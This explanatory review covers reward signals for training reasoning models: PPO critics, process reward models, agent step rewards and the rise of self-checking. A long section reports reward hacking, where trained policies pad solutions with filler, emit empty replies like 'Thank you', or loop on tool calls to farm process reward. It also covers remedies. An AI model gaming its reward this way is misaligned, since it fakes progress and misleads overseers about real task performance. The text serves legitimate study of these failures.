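The critic's explained variance, a standard measure of how much of the variation in rewards a critic predicts, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it was not obviously undertrained. But a critic can probably do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps of the same solution. The critic's errors also grew later in a solution, while those of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorizes the openings of solutions, which resemble its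 training data, and generalizes badly to the more varied text that follows.

The DeepSeek team expects critics to work even less well on long chains of thought. A model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at the start, so a partial response is a weaker predictor of how the attempt will end.

Better value estimates did improve training. The runs with PPO's critic and with sampled continuations differed only in how they estimated value, and both used settings that the researchers had tuned for the critic. Each update with sampled continuations took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion one. But the larger model needed 2.8 times fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy and the smaller one 9 times fewer, so they reached it 1.5 and 3 times faster overall. For the smaller model, using nine continuations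 per prefix gave higher accuracy than using three or one. At any given accuracy on the training problems, the models trained with sampled continuations also did better on new problems than those trained with the critic. So step-level credit was valuable in these experiments, but PPO's critic estimated it poorly. However, the solutions were short compared with R1's, and sampling from every step takes much more compute as solutions get longer.

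### Critics in longer runs

Two groups soon trained critics successfully on longer reasoning. To see what they changed, it helps to know how PPO turns a critic's values into credit. For each token, it computes the change in the critic's estimate,

δ = V(after the token) − V(before the token),

with the reward in place of the first term at the last token. The credit for a token is a weighted sum of its own change and all the later ones:

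A = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ belongs to the token itself, δ₂ to the next token, and so on. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the credit depends entirely on the critic's judgement of that one token. If λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel and the credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

The table applies this to the invented example, treating each step as one token and assuming a perfect critic.

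| Method and ending | Credit for the slip | Credit for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, any ending | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| λ = 1, right answer | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| λ = 1, wrong answer | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| GRPO, right answer | +1 | +1 |
| GRPO, wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

With λ = 1, a successful rollout reinforces the slip a little, but it reinforces the correction three times as much. If the rollout fails, the correction is barely penalized. Averaged over the endings, the credit is −0.6 for the slip and +0.6 for the correction, the same as with λ = 0. If the critic were perfect, λ = 0 would be better because it is less noisy, but if the critic is inaccurate, λ = 0 trains the policy on the critic's mistakes.

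Many PPO implementations set λ to 0.95. For a token 100 tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so in a long solution almost every token's credit comes from the critic alone. The DeepSeek team compared PPO with GRPO on MATH and found PPO considerably worse at λ = 0.95 but nearly as good at λ = 1. The team chose GRPO because it needed less tuning and no second large network.

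Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO, λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO, which has no critic, so the two results can be roughly compared. The PPO model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's model, and was ahead by about half a point on two other benchmarks. It took a tenth as many training steps, though the computation per step depends on how many solutions each step uses. Hu and colleagues did not train a version without a critic on their own data, so the critic may not be the reason for the difference.

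Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, obtained a much larger improvement at ByteDance with the same base model. Ordinary PPO with λ = 0.95 collapsed, and the model began to answer without reasoning. They traced the collapse to the critic's starting point. Like many teams, they had initialized the critic from a reward model trained to score complete responses, which tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. They therefore first trained the critic alone, on the final results of responses from a fixed policy. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's own training targets, and for the policy they made λ depend on the length of the response:

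λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

For a response of 10,000 tokens, this gives 0.998. The weights then add up to about 500, one twentieth of the response's length, so the critic's estimates still affect credit over long passages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO with λ = 0.95 | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
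| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| GRPO, DeepSeek's run | 47 |
| PPO with λ = 1, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48 |
| DAPO, a critic-free method | 50 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct solutions | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the critic's contribution, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. Without this imitation, the lead is 4 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem exam. A badly prepared critic ruins the training and lowers the score by far more than that, while a well-prepared one is at least competitive with GRPO and DAPO.

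These runs also bear on the worry that a critic hinders exploration. Responses grew longer in both, and VAPO's grew more than DAPO's. Hu and colleagues found that correct responses with phrases such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than average, and that their length began to rise faster at the same point in training as the reward. Evidently a critic does not prevent a model from learning long, self-correcting reasoning. But late in training, VAPO's next-token choices became less varied than DAPO's, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this may hinder exploration. A critic may therefore hinder exploration, as the Kimi team hypothesized, but have other benefits that outweighed this harm.

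The success of critics does not rebut DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, because errors in the two have different effects. A critic keeps learning from the results of the current policy, and with λ = 1 its errors add noise without changing the average policy update. A PRM's scores usually become part of the reward, so its errors can change the objective the policy is trained on. Hu and colleagues kept their critic but avoided elaborate rewards, which they had found unnecessary in early experiments and potentially open to reward hacking.

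### Can a step reward avoid DeepSeek's objections?

Step scores have outperformed outcome-only rewards in some training experiments, including those with the Math-Shepherd PRM and the unsupervised PRM, but the models in those comparisons had at most 7 billion parameters. The DeepSeek team found that its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gained little on AIME from pure reinforcement learning and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, whereas larger models improved substantially. Results from small models may therefore be weak evidence about whether a PRM would help a large one.

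Progress rewards address the exploration argument because they depend on another policy's chance of success, so a useful step can earn credit even when the current policy goes on to fail. Setlur and colleagues report that this improves exploration in both reinforcement learning and search. In search, PRMs trained on progress were over 8% more accurate than outcome reward models and used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The other policy can help substantially even when it is weaker than the one in training. Labeling could therefore take less computation, since a small model can write the continuations.

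PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), by Cui and colleagues, responds most fully to DeepSeek's list. It trains an implicit PRM alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes the procedure. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers. PRIME uses these marks to update the PRM on the same solutions. It then adds the PRM's scores to the outcome reward and compares each solution with the average of the others in its group.

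PRIME doesn't need step labels, and it doesn't need a definition of a step because its PRM scores individual tokens. Each update retrains the PRM on the policy's own rollouts, so retraining isn't a separate project. These data suit the implicit PRM, since Yuan and colleagues found that it improved more with additional solutions per problem than with additional problems.

The constant updating should also make hacking harder. If the policy starts using a phrase that earns high scores but leads to wrong answers, the checker marks those solutions as wrong and the PRM learns to lower their scores. Updating doesn't protect against a phrase that leaves the answer unchanged, because the marks contain no evidence against it. PRIME also still has to train and run another language model throughout, so the objection about computation remains.

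Several other methods avoid step annotation. Zheng and colleagues describe one that derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct, and another that transfers to a PRM what an outcome reward model has learned. How a system combines the step scores also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* warns that crediting a step with the PRM scores of all later steps accumulates errors and lets a policy gain reward from a few steps with falsely high scores. To limit this effect, the PURE method transforms the step scores before using them.

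### Agents brought step-level rewards back

In 2026, many researchers used step-level rewards to train agents that run programs, search or operate a computer. Their papers describe particular systems and do not establish how the largest laboratories train their main models, but they do show that the reasons for and against step-level rewards balance differently for agents.

One difference is the length of an attempt. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains agents to fix software, a task that can take tens to hundreds of interactions before a test suite accepts or rejects the result. Zhang notes that if the only reward comes from the tests, one wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *SWE-TRACE* uses GRPO with a PRM that judges intermediate actions against a written rubric.

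Steps are also easier to define and judge. An agent's turn has a clear beginning and end, and the environment responds to it, perhaps with an error message or a new page. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the PRM sees both the action and this response before it gives a score, so it has evidence that a PRM reading a line of algebra lacks. The system collects m independent scores r for the turn and adds their average to the outcome o:

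reward for the turn = o + (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m

*OpenClaw-RL* supports combining step scores with outcomes by citing RLAnything, another 2026 system, which consistently did better with both than with outcomes alone on computer interfaces, text games and coding. Comparing turns from different rollouts is less straightforward, because two agents may be in quite different situations by the same turn. *OpenClaw-RL* nevertheless compares turns with the same number, such as the fifth turn of one rollout with the fifth of another.

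*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) divides an agent's work into stages and rewards each one. In one case, these rewards showed progress that the outcome reward did not. A model with 27 billion parameters failed a difficult programming task before training and at two later checkpoints, so the outcome reward was −1 each time. Meanwhile, the share of stages that earned a positive reward rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6, and the model solved the task at the next checkpoint. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often stage rewards reveal such progress.

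*AREX* (2026) also tries to avoid rewarding plausible steps that lead nowhere. It trains an agent for long research tasks and gives a bonus for key steps only if the final result is valid. However, a good step in a failed attempt then gets no bonus, and rewarding such steps is one of the main reasons to use step rewards.

*ViStep-RL* (2026) tested what a step reward should measure, using a visual agent with 3 billion parameters and a graph that tracks how much of the task is complete. On 500 tasks, the agent's success rate was 25.8% when it was rewarded for the change in progress at each step, 23.8% with no progress reward, and 22.6% when it was rewarded for the total progress so far. Rewarding total progress therefore appears to have been worse than using no progress reward. It gives the agent credit again at every step for work it has already done, while rewarding the change gives credit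 only for new progress.

Some agent training still ends without step scores. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) first trains an agent that writes research reports on individual actions with reference answers. The last phase removes the references, and a language model judges only the finished report. This is meant to let the agent explore more freely and eventually outperform the teacher model whose actions it learned from, which is close to the Kimi team's reason.

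## How do models exploit a process reward model they are trained against?

The DeepSeek team thought that a policy trained against a learned PRM would inevitably hack it, but did not describe how. Other groups have documented the hacking in smaller models, where the policy learned to produce text that the PRM scored highly but that did little or nothing to solve the problem. The kind of text depended on how the training procedure combined the step scores and how much of the solution the PRM was given when it scored a step.

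### Padding

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. If the training reward is the sum of these scores, the solution gets 2.6. Adding three filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the reward to 5.3 without improving the step that scored 0.2. Any true statement can serve as filler, such as a restatement of the question, and training a PRM to recognize errors doesn't teach it to score such statements low.

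Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO. The reward was a bonus for a correct final answer plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. They had trained the PRM on hard labels from eight continuations per step. During training, solutions grew longer and had more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One solution, to a problem about the tenth term of a sequence, opened with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Much later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but they still raised the solution's total, which reached 146.42.

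The 5-point bonus for a correct answer could not prevent this, because six filler steps scored at 0.9 each add up to 5.4 points. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on the bonus alone. With the PRM's scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Rescaling the scores to a common mean and spread, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

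The obvious remedies don't work well. Dividing the sum by the number of steps still rewards filler that scores above the average, and in the example such filler raises the reward from 0.65 to 0.76. A fixed penalty per step deters only filler that scores less than the penalty, and a penalty close to 0.9 would deter good steps too. When Gao and colleagues padded solutions artificially, both methods could still give the padded version a higher reward than the original.

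Two other changes stabilized training. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, the four steps get rewards of 0, 0, −0.5 and 0. A filler step that scores 0.9 also gets 0, so adding filler doesn't raise the policy's reward. Only avoiding low-scoring steps does.

The second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets 0 because the answer bonus already covers it. The four steps in the example get 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. When training sums the rewards from a given step to the end, the later scores cancel, so the step's credit is its own score plus the answer bonus. The PRM's contribution stays below 1 however many steps follow.

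Delta subtracts in the opposite direction to an advantage, so it does not reward progress. A filler step that scores 0.9 gets slightly more credit than a useful step that scores 0.8, and the answer bonus has to outweigh the difference. Clipping the scores first removes this difference because both steps then get 0. This may be why combining Clip and Delta worked best, with 31.4% on MATH compared with 30.3% for Clip alone and 30.7% for Delta alone.

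The improvement over the answer bonus alone was small. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the clipped and subtracted scores changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always wrote its most probable next token. With random sampling, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points. The remedies made the PRM safe to train against, but these results give only a weak reason to use one.

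Padding can occur whenever the reward doesn't penalize extra material, even if step scores aren't added up. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a setting where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features of the situation decided it. One reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so naming too many never lowered it. After 150 updates, the model named about eight features per explanation, including one where only three mattered. The reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

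The explanations in those runs did not become noticeably longer, so a length penalty would have missed the padding. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with other models and settings. The amount of damage varied, but the true score always ended up lower than with the exact reward.

### The minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies summing step scores as the main cause of PRM hacking. Its method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score, as many Best-of-N systems do. In the example, the minimum is 0.2 with or without the filler. The worst step receives a credit of 0.2, and so do all the steps before it, because they led the policy to it. Later steps receive 0, since they cannot change the minimum.

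In practice, PURE computes a weighted sum in which the lowest scores have nearly all the weight:

weight of a step = exp(−score/T) / Σ over all steps of exp(−score/T)

At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the weighted scores of the four original steps sum to 0.205, and adding the three filler steps raises the total to 0.207.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, and it located errors on ProcessBench slightly better than Qwen's comparable PRM, so the hacks they recorded were not the result of an unusually poor PRM. With summed scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates. The policy's solutions often opened with a few planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, and then made mistakes in the calculation. Summed credit reinforced the planning and discouraged the calculation, so the model learned to describe how to solve a problem without solving it. After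 80 updates, its average score over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

With the minimum, the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained stably for more than 200 updates and reached 49.3% without any checked answers. Training on checked answers alone reached 48.3%. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

The minimum has a different weakness, which appears when the example includes a reply with almost no content. The rewards below leave out any bonus for the final answer.

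| Reward rule | Original four steps | With three filler steps | A single empty step scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Clip, η = 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the sum ranks the empty reply below the original solution. Under the minimum, each additional step risks lowering the reward, so the safest solution contains nothing that could be wrong. At about update 270, the policy trained on the minimum alone began to answer "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Its PRM reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in all their experiments without checked answers. They attribute this to the fact that an ordinary PRM scores each step from only the question and the text up to that point, without information about whether a solution follows. It can therefore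 score "Thank you" as a harmless opening even when that is the whole response. They suggest that a generative PRM might avoid the problem, but they did not test one.

*Logs of PURE*, the project's published training records, documents a hack opposite to padding, in which answers shrank to a single, extremely long step. The cause was the baseline, the average that the procedure subtracts from the rewards. For each step in a solution, an early version subtracted the other solutions' average score per step. Suppose two solutions each earn a total of 0.2 and the baseline is 0.05 per step. A four-step solution is left with 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0, whereas a one-step solution is left with 0.15. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them. The PRM then had to judge the whole solution at once, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Calculating the baseline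 per token instead removed the incentive.

### How many checked answers does a PRM need?

Cheng and colleagues next combined the PRM's scores with a bonus of 1 for each answer that was checked and found correct. The PRM scored solutions to all 8,000 training problems, and *Logs of PURE* reports results with answers checked for all 8,000 problems, for 800 and for 80.

| Training signal | AMC23 | Average of the other four benchmarks | Average of all five |
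|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.3 |
| PRM and 80 checked answers | 65.0 | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| PRM and 800 checked answers | 82.5 | 46.0 | 53.3 |
| PRM and 8,000 checked answers | 72.5 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| 8,000 checked answers only | 60.0 | 45.3 | 48.3 |

The best share of checked answers is unknown. The run with 800, or a tenth, scored highest, but most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it solved four more than the run with 8,000. On the other four benchmarks, all five runs are within two points of each other. The scores also come from the best version saved during each run, which favours lucky results. The run with 80 checked answers did worse than the run with none, though 80 correct signals seem unlikely to have caused that. On two other Qwen models, combining the PRM with 800 checked answers beat both the PRM alone and checked answers alone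 by at least two points, so some checked answers probably do help.

The effect on stability matters more than these differences. With 800 checked answers and the minimum rule, the policy did not fall back on empty replies. With the same 800 and summed scores, it collapsed as early as it did with no checked answers. Training with summed scores was stable only with all 8,000 checked answers, and it then reached an average of 51.2%. The minimum rule limits the PRM's contribution, which seems to have made a small number of checked answers much more effective.

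Even so, it is unclear why 800 checked answers were enough. An empty reply loses at most 1 point on one problem in ten, or 0.1 points on average, which is small compared with the high score the PRM gives it. These runs lasted 500 updates, so the checked answers may have delayed the hack rather than prevented it.

### Elaborate text and empty text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined the weaknesses of already trained PRMs before training any policy against them. They tested Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which is meant to detect the first error. They therefore used the last step's score for Skywork's PRMs and the lowest step score for Qwen's.

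In the first test, GPT-4o edited thousands of solutions from ProcessBench. Rewording a solution, making it wordier or terser, or reordering the text within a step lowered the average score by only 0.01 to 0.04. Changes that broke the logic had larger but very uneven effects on the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Change | Average change, Qwen's PRM | Average change, Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
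| A false assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's results for the unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to its main text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly misses it. But in the summary table above, Qwen's PRM has the larger average drop, and Skywork's average of −0.20 is hard to reconcile with a typical drop of 0.8. This test therefore doesn't show which PRM is better at checking that a solution belongs to its question.

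Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. This seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose average scores in their tests changed sharply in response to changed numbers and false assumptions. Some of the unevenness may also be harmless, because ProcessBench contains many flawed solutions, and a score already near zero cannot fall much further.

In the second test, the team used an optimizer to search for strings of tokens that raise a PRM's score when added to flawed solutions. They searched using eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then tried the strings on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. On these new problems, a 100-token string raised the average score of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from 0.305 to 0.924. Strings of the same length raised the larger Skywork PRM's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the score from Qwen's PRM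 fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The researchers attribute the Qwen result to the minimum rule, since raising one step's score does not help while another stays low. The comparison between the two families of PRM is only rough, because eight solutions are a small sample and the strings went in different places for each family.

Qwen's PRM resisted these strings, but a policy trained against it still exploited it. In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy output only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors has nothing to penalize. The same weakness led to the "Thank you" output under PURE, which used a different PRM.

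With Skywork's small PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. Here the solutions became elaborate rather than empty. To find out how much of the increase was due to style, the researchers had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average scores were 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording. The calculation is

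total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

style share = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The remaining 57% reflects features the PRM rewarded that survived rewording, which could include impressive-looking but irrelevant mathematics. It doesn't measure better reasoning, because almost none of the trained policy's answers were correct. The 43% is also uncertain. In the first test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 points on average, but the paper doesn't report this figure for the smaller PRM used here. If the smaller PRM lowers its score whenever someone rewords a solution, some of the 0.169 has nothing to do with training. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown how much.

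### How general are these failures?

The GRPO experiment was a hard test for any reward, including one for correct answers, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems and so had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. The team did not test an outcome reward, either alone or combined with a PRM. Both PRMs gave high or near-maximal scores to worthless text, and ordinary training led the policy to produce it. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a more capable policy would start producing such text on problems it can solve.

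*VeriGate* (2026) reports the same divergence in another training run that used a PRM's score as the only reward. The score rose rapidly, but the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. In one example, a neatly structured solution earned a high PRM score despite a basic error that led to a wrong answer.

However, some training runs on PRM scores alone went well, including two of the three that Gadetsky and colleagues carried out with their unsupervised PRM. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems. The model averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks when trained with a generative PRM, 44.1% with the same kind of PRM without written explanations, and 43.9% with a reward based on known answers.

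Rahman and colleagues block the hacks above by using a single binary reward instead of a sum or minimum of step scores. The PRM evaluates each step of the finished solution and then outputs one yes or no for the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the output is yes and the solution contains exactly one final answer with nothing after it, and 0 otherwise. An empty reply fails the format check, and padding cannot raise a binary reward. They also describe a variant that adds a bonus for the fraction of steps judged correct, which rewards padding again. In a solution with one error in four steps, adding six correct filler steps raises that fraction from 0.75 to 0.9.

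The drawback of the simpler reward is that it gives every step the same credit, as a checked answer does. The comparison with checked answers also favours the PRM in one respect, because the PRM had 14 billion parameters and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model. It could therefore pass on knowledge that the 7-billion-parameter policy lacked.

### What would checked answers fail to prevent?

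Checking final answers helps most against habits that make the answer wrong. *VeriGate* uses the PRM's scores only when the rollouts in a group are all correct or all incorrect. GRPO learns nothing from the checker's rewards on such a group, because every rollout has the average reward. If the policy picks up a bad habit from the PRM on problems it never solves, the habit will also cause failures on problems it sometimes solves, where the checker's rewards are used instead and penalize it. In the paper's experiments, this method was much less prone to hacking than using the PRM's score as the only reward. When the policy's own verdict replaces the checker's, such habits are no longer corrected in this way, and training can collapse.

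When problems are too hard for the model, checking the final answer does not by itself stop the model from exploiting the PRM. An empty reply and a serious but unsuccessful attempt both earn zero for the answer, so training reinforces whichever one the PRM scores higher. This would usually have been the case in the AIME experiment even if it had included an outcome reward.

Problems that are too easy have a similar effect. In one of the access-rule experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision. The model got nearly every decision right from the start, and 137 of the 150 updates contained no learning signal. If a PRM's score had been part of the reward, it would have determined those updates almost entirely.

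Exploits that leave the answer unchanged are harder to prevent. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE's minimum rule, 800 checked answers and double weight on the PRM. Until update 360, all the long, repetitive solutions were incorrect. Then the policy began to produce some that contained the right answer, which the checker rewarded, and training collapsed at update 365. The team tried using a program to detect repetitive solutions and count them as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words, which the program missed. The PRM also missed the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it.

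An agent can also keep collecting process reward until it runs out of turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used GRPO to train a video-editing agent on an outcome reward and scores for the quality of each turn. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to inspect the material and often never delivered an edit. It hit the interaction limit in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome reward alone. Inspecting the material is useful up to a point, so no single turn was scored wrongly. Gradually reducing the weight of the process reward to zero fixed most of the damage. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training. On a fourth, Fine Cut, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only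 training.

The last problem lies in the PRM's training data. PRIME trains its PRM on checked answers, which contain no evidence against a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly. Rahman and colleagues found a related bias when they gave a model the known answer while it labelled steps. The model tended to approve flawed steps if the solution's final answer was right and to reject sound steps if it was wrong. A PRM trained on these labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors. This was slightly below the 67.5 scored by a PRM trained on majority votes among 16 judgements made without the answer. A policy trained against a PRM with this bias could earn full reward for an invalid argument that reaches the right answer, because neither the PRM nor the answer checker would detect the fault.

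## How does checking arise when only the final answer is rewarded?

Self-verification became widely known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. To make it, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, with GRPO, without first showing it worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reward depended on the accuracy and format of the output.

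As training went on, accuracy rose and responses grew longer. The DeepSeek team also reported an "aha moment", in which the model went back to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes part of that passage: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues report that "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent over the run. They note that people often credit reinforcement learning with teaching models to write "wait" before they reconsider a step.

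### How an answer reward can spread a check

GRPO can only reinforce text that the policy has sampled, so learning to check has to start with checks that the base model already writes occasionally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model checks its work in 5% of its solutions to a question, and succeeds in 50% of the solutions with a check and 30% of those without. Its overall success rate is then 31%. Every correct solution gets a credit of +1.49 and every wrong one −0.67, with or without a check. But solutions with a check are correct more often, so their credit averages +0.41, compared with −0.02 for the others. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in successful rollouts, including the words that begin a check, so the policy checks a little more often the next time.

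The speed of this process depends on how common checks already are. If a policy makes a single choice, to check with probability p or not to check, the average push on the log-odds of checking is

push = p(1 − p) × (success rate with a check − success rate without) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The factor p is there because only that share of the rollouts contains a check to reinforce. The factor 1 − p is there because a choice that is already almost certain cannot become much more probable.

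| Solutions with a check | Overall success rate | Average credit with a check | Average credit without | Push towards checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30% | +0.44 | −0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 5% | 31% | +0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 40% | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 49% | +0.02 | −0.38 | 0.02 |

The push toward checking is about 500 times stronger when the policy checks 5% of the time than when it checks 0.01% of the time. Checking can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, even though the reward and training method stay the same. This may partly explain why reflection seems to appear suddenly. It also means that a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero never starts, and a very rare one may never be reinforced. At a 5% checking rate, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one check, compared with only 0.16% at a 0.01% rate.

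### Why useless checks spread too

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so if a rollout solves the problem and then verifies that 2 + 2 = 4, the verification gets as much credit as the solution. If a check doesn't affect the chance of success, updates don't change its probability on average. But in a small group of rollouts, the check may well appear only in the successful ones, and the update then makes it more likely.

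Useless checks can also become more common as solutions improve. Suppose a policy ends every sound solution, and no other, with a formulaic check that never changes anything. If training raises the share of sound solutions from 40% to 80%, the share of solutions with a formulaic check doubles too. The same weights produce every sentence, so an update that makes "wait" more probable after an error probably also makes it somewhat more probable after a correct step.

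Kou and colleagues measured this kind of spillover in OLMo-3 7B, a model whose developers released its intermediate training stages. They gave the model correct openings of solutions and copies with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning on the base model raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. So the model mostly learned to write "wait" after errors, but it also raised more false alarms. These rates don't show whether a false alarm changes the answer.

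Longer responses are weaker evidence of checking than they seem, because the training formula can lengthen them. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's credit by its number of tokens. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens therefore gets four times the penalty per token of a wrong solution of 4,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong solutions less than short ones. Among correct solutions, the division favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Responses grew longer in both runs. With standard GRPO, they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, whereas the corrected version limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter.

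Liu and colleagues found the same division in popular PPO code, including that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the growing responses in that run may also be partly an artefact. But according to the DeepSeek team, PPO may also discourage long responses, because it usually subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from the starting model, and these penalties add up. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward.

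### Was the checking already there?

The evidence is mostly against calling self-checking "emergent", if that means reinforcement learning created it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 questions from MATH to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from. Before any reinforcement learning, some of its responses already contained "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" or a proposal to verify the conditions of the problem. Nearly all the base models in the study reflected on their work to some extent. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. That comparison is weak evidence about whether reflection helps, since a model may reflect more on the questions it finds hard.

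The habit of checking could have come from the base model's training data. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek team writes that this data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The team concludes that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces and could therefore produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. One reason the team did not start with human-written solutions is that they often leave out reflection and verification. In terms of the formula above, imitating such solutions could lower p before reinforcement learning begins.

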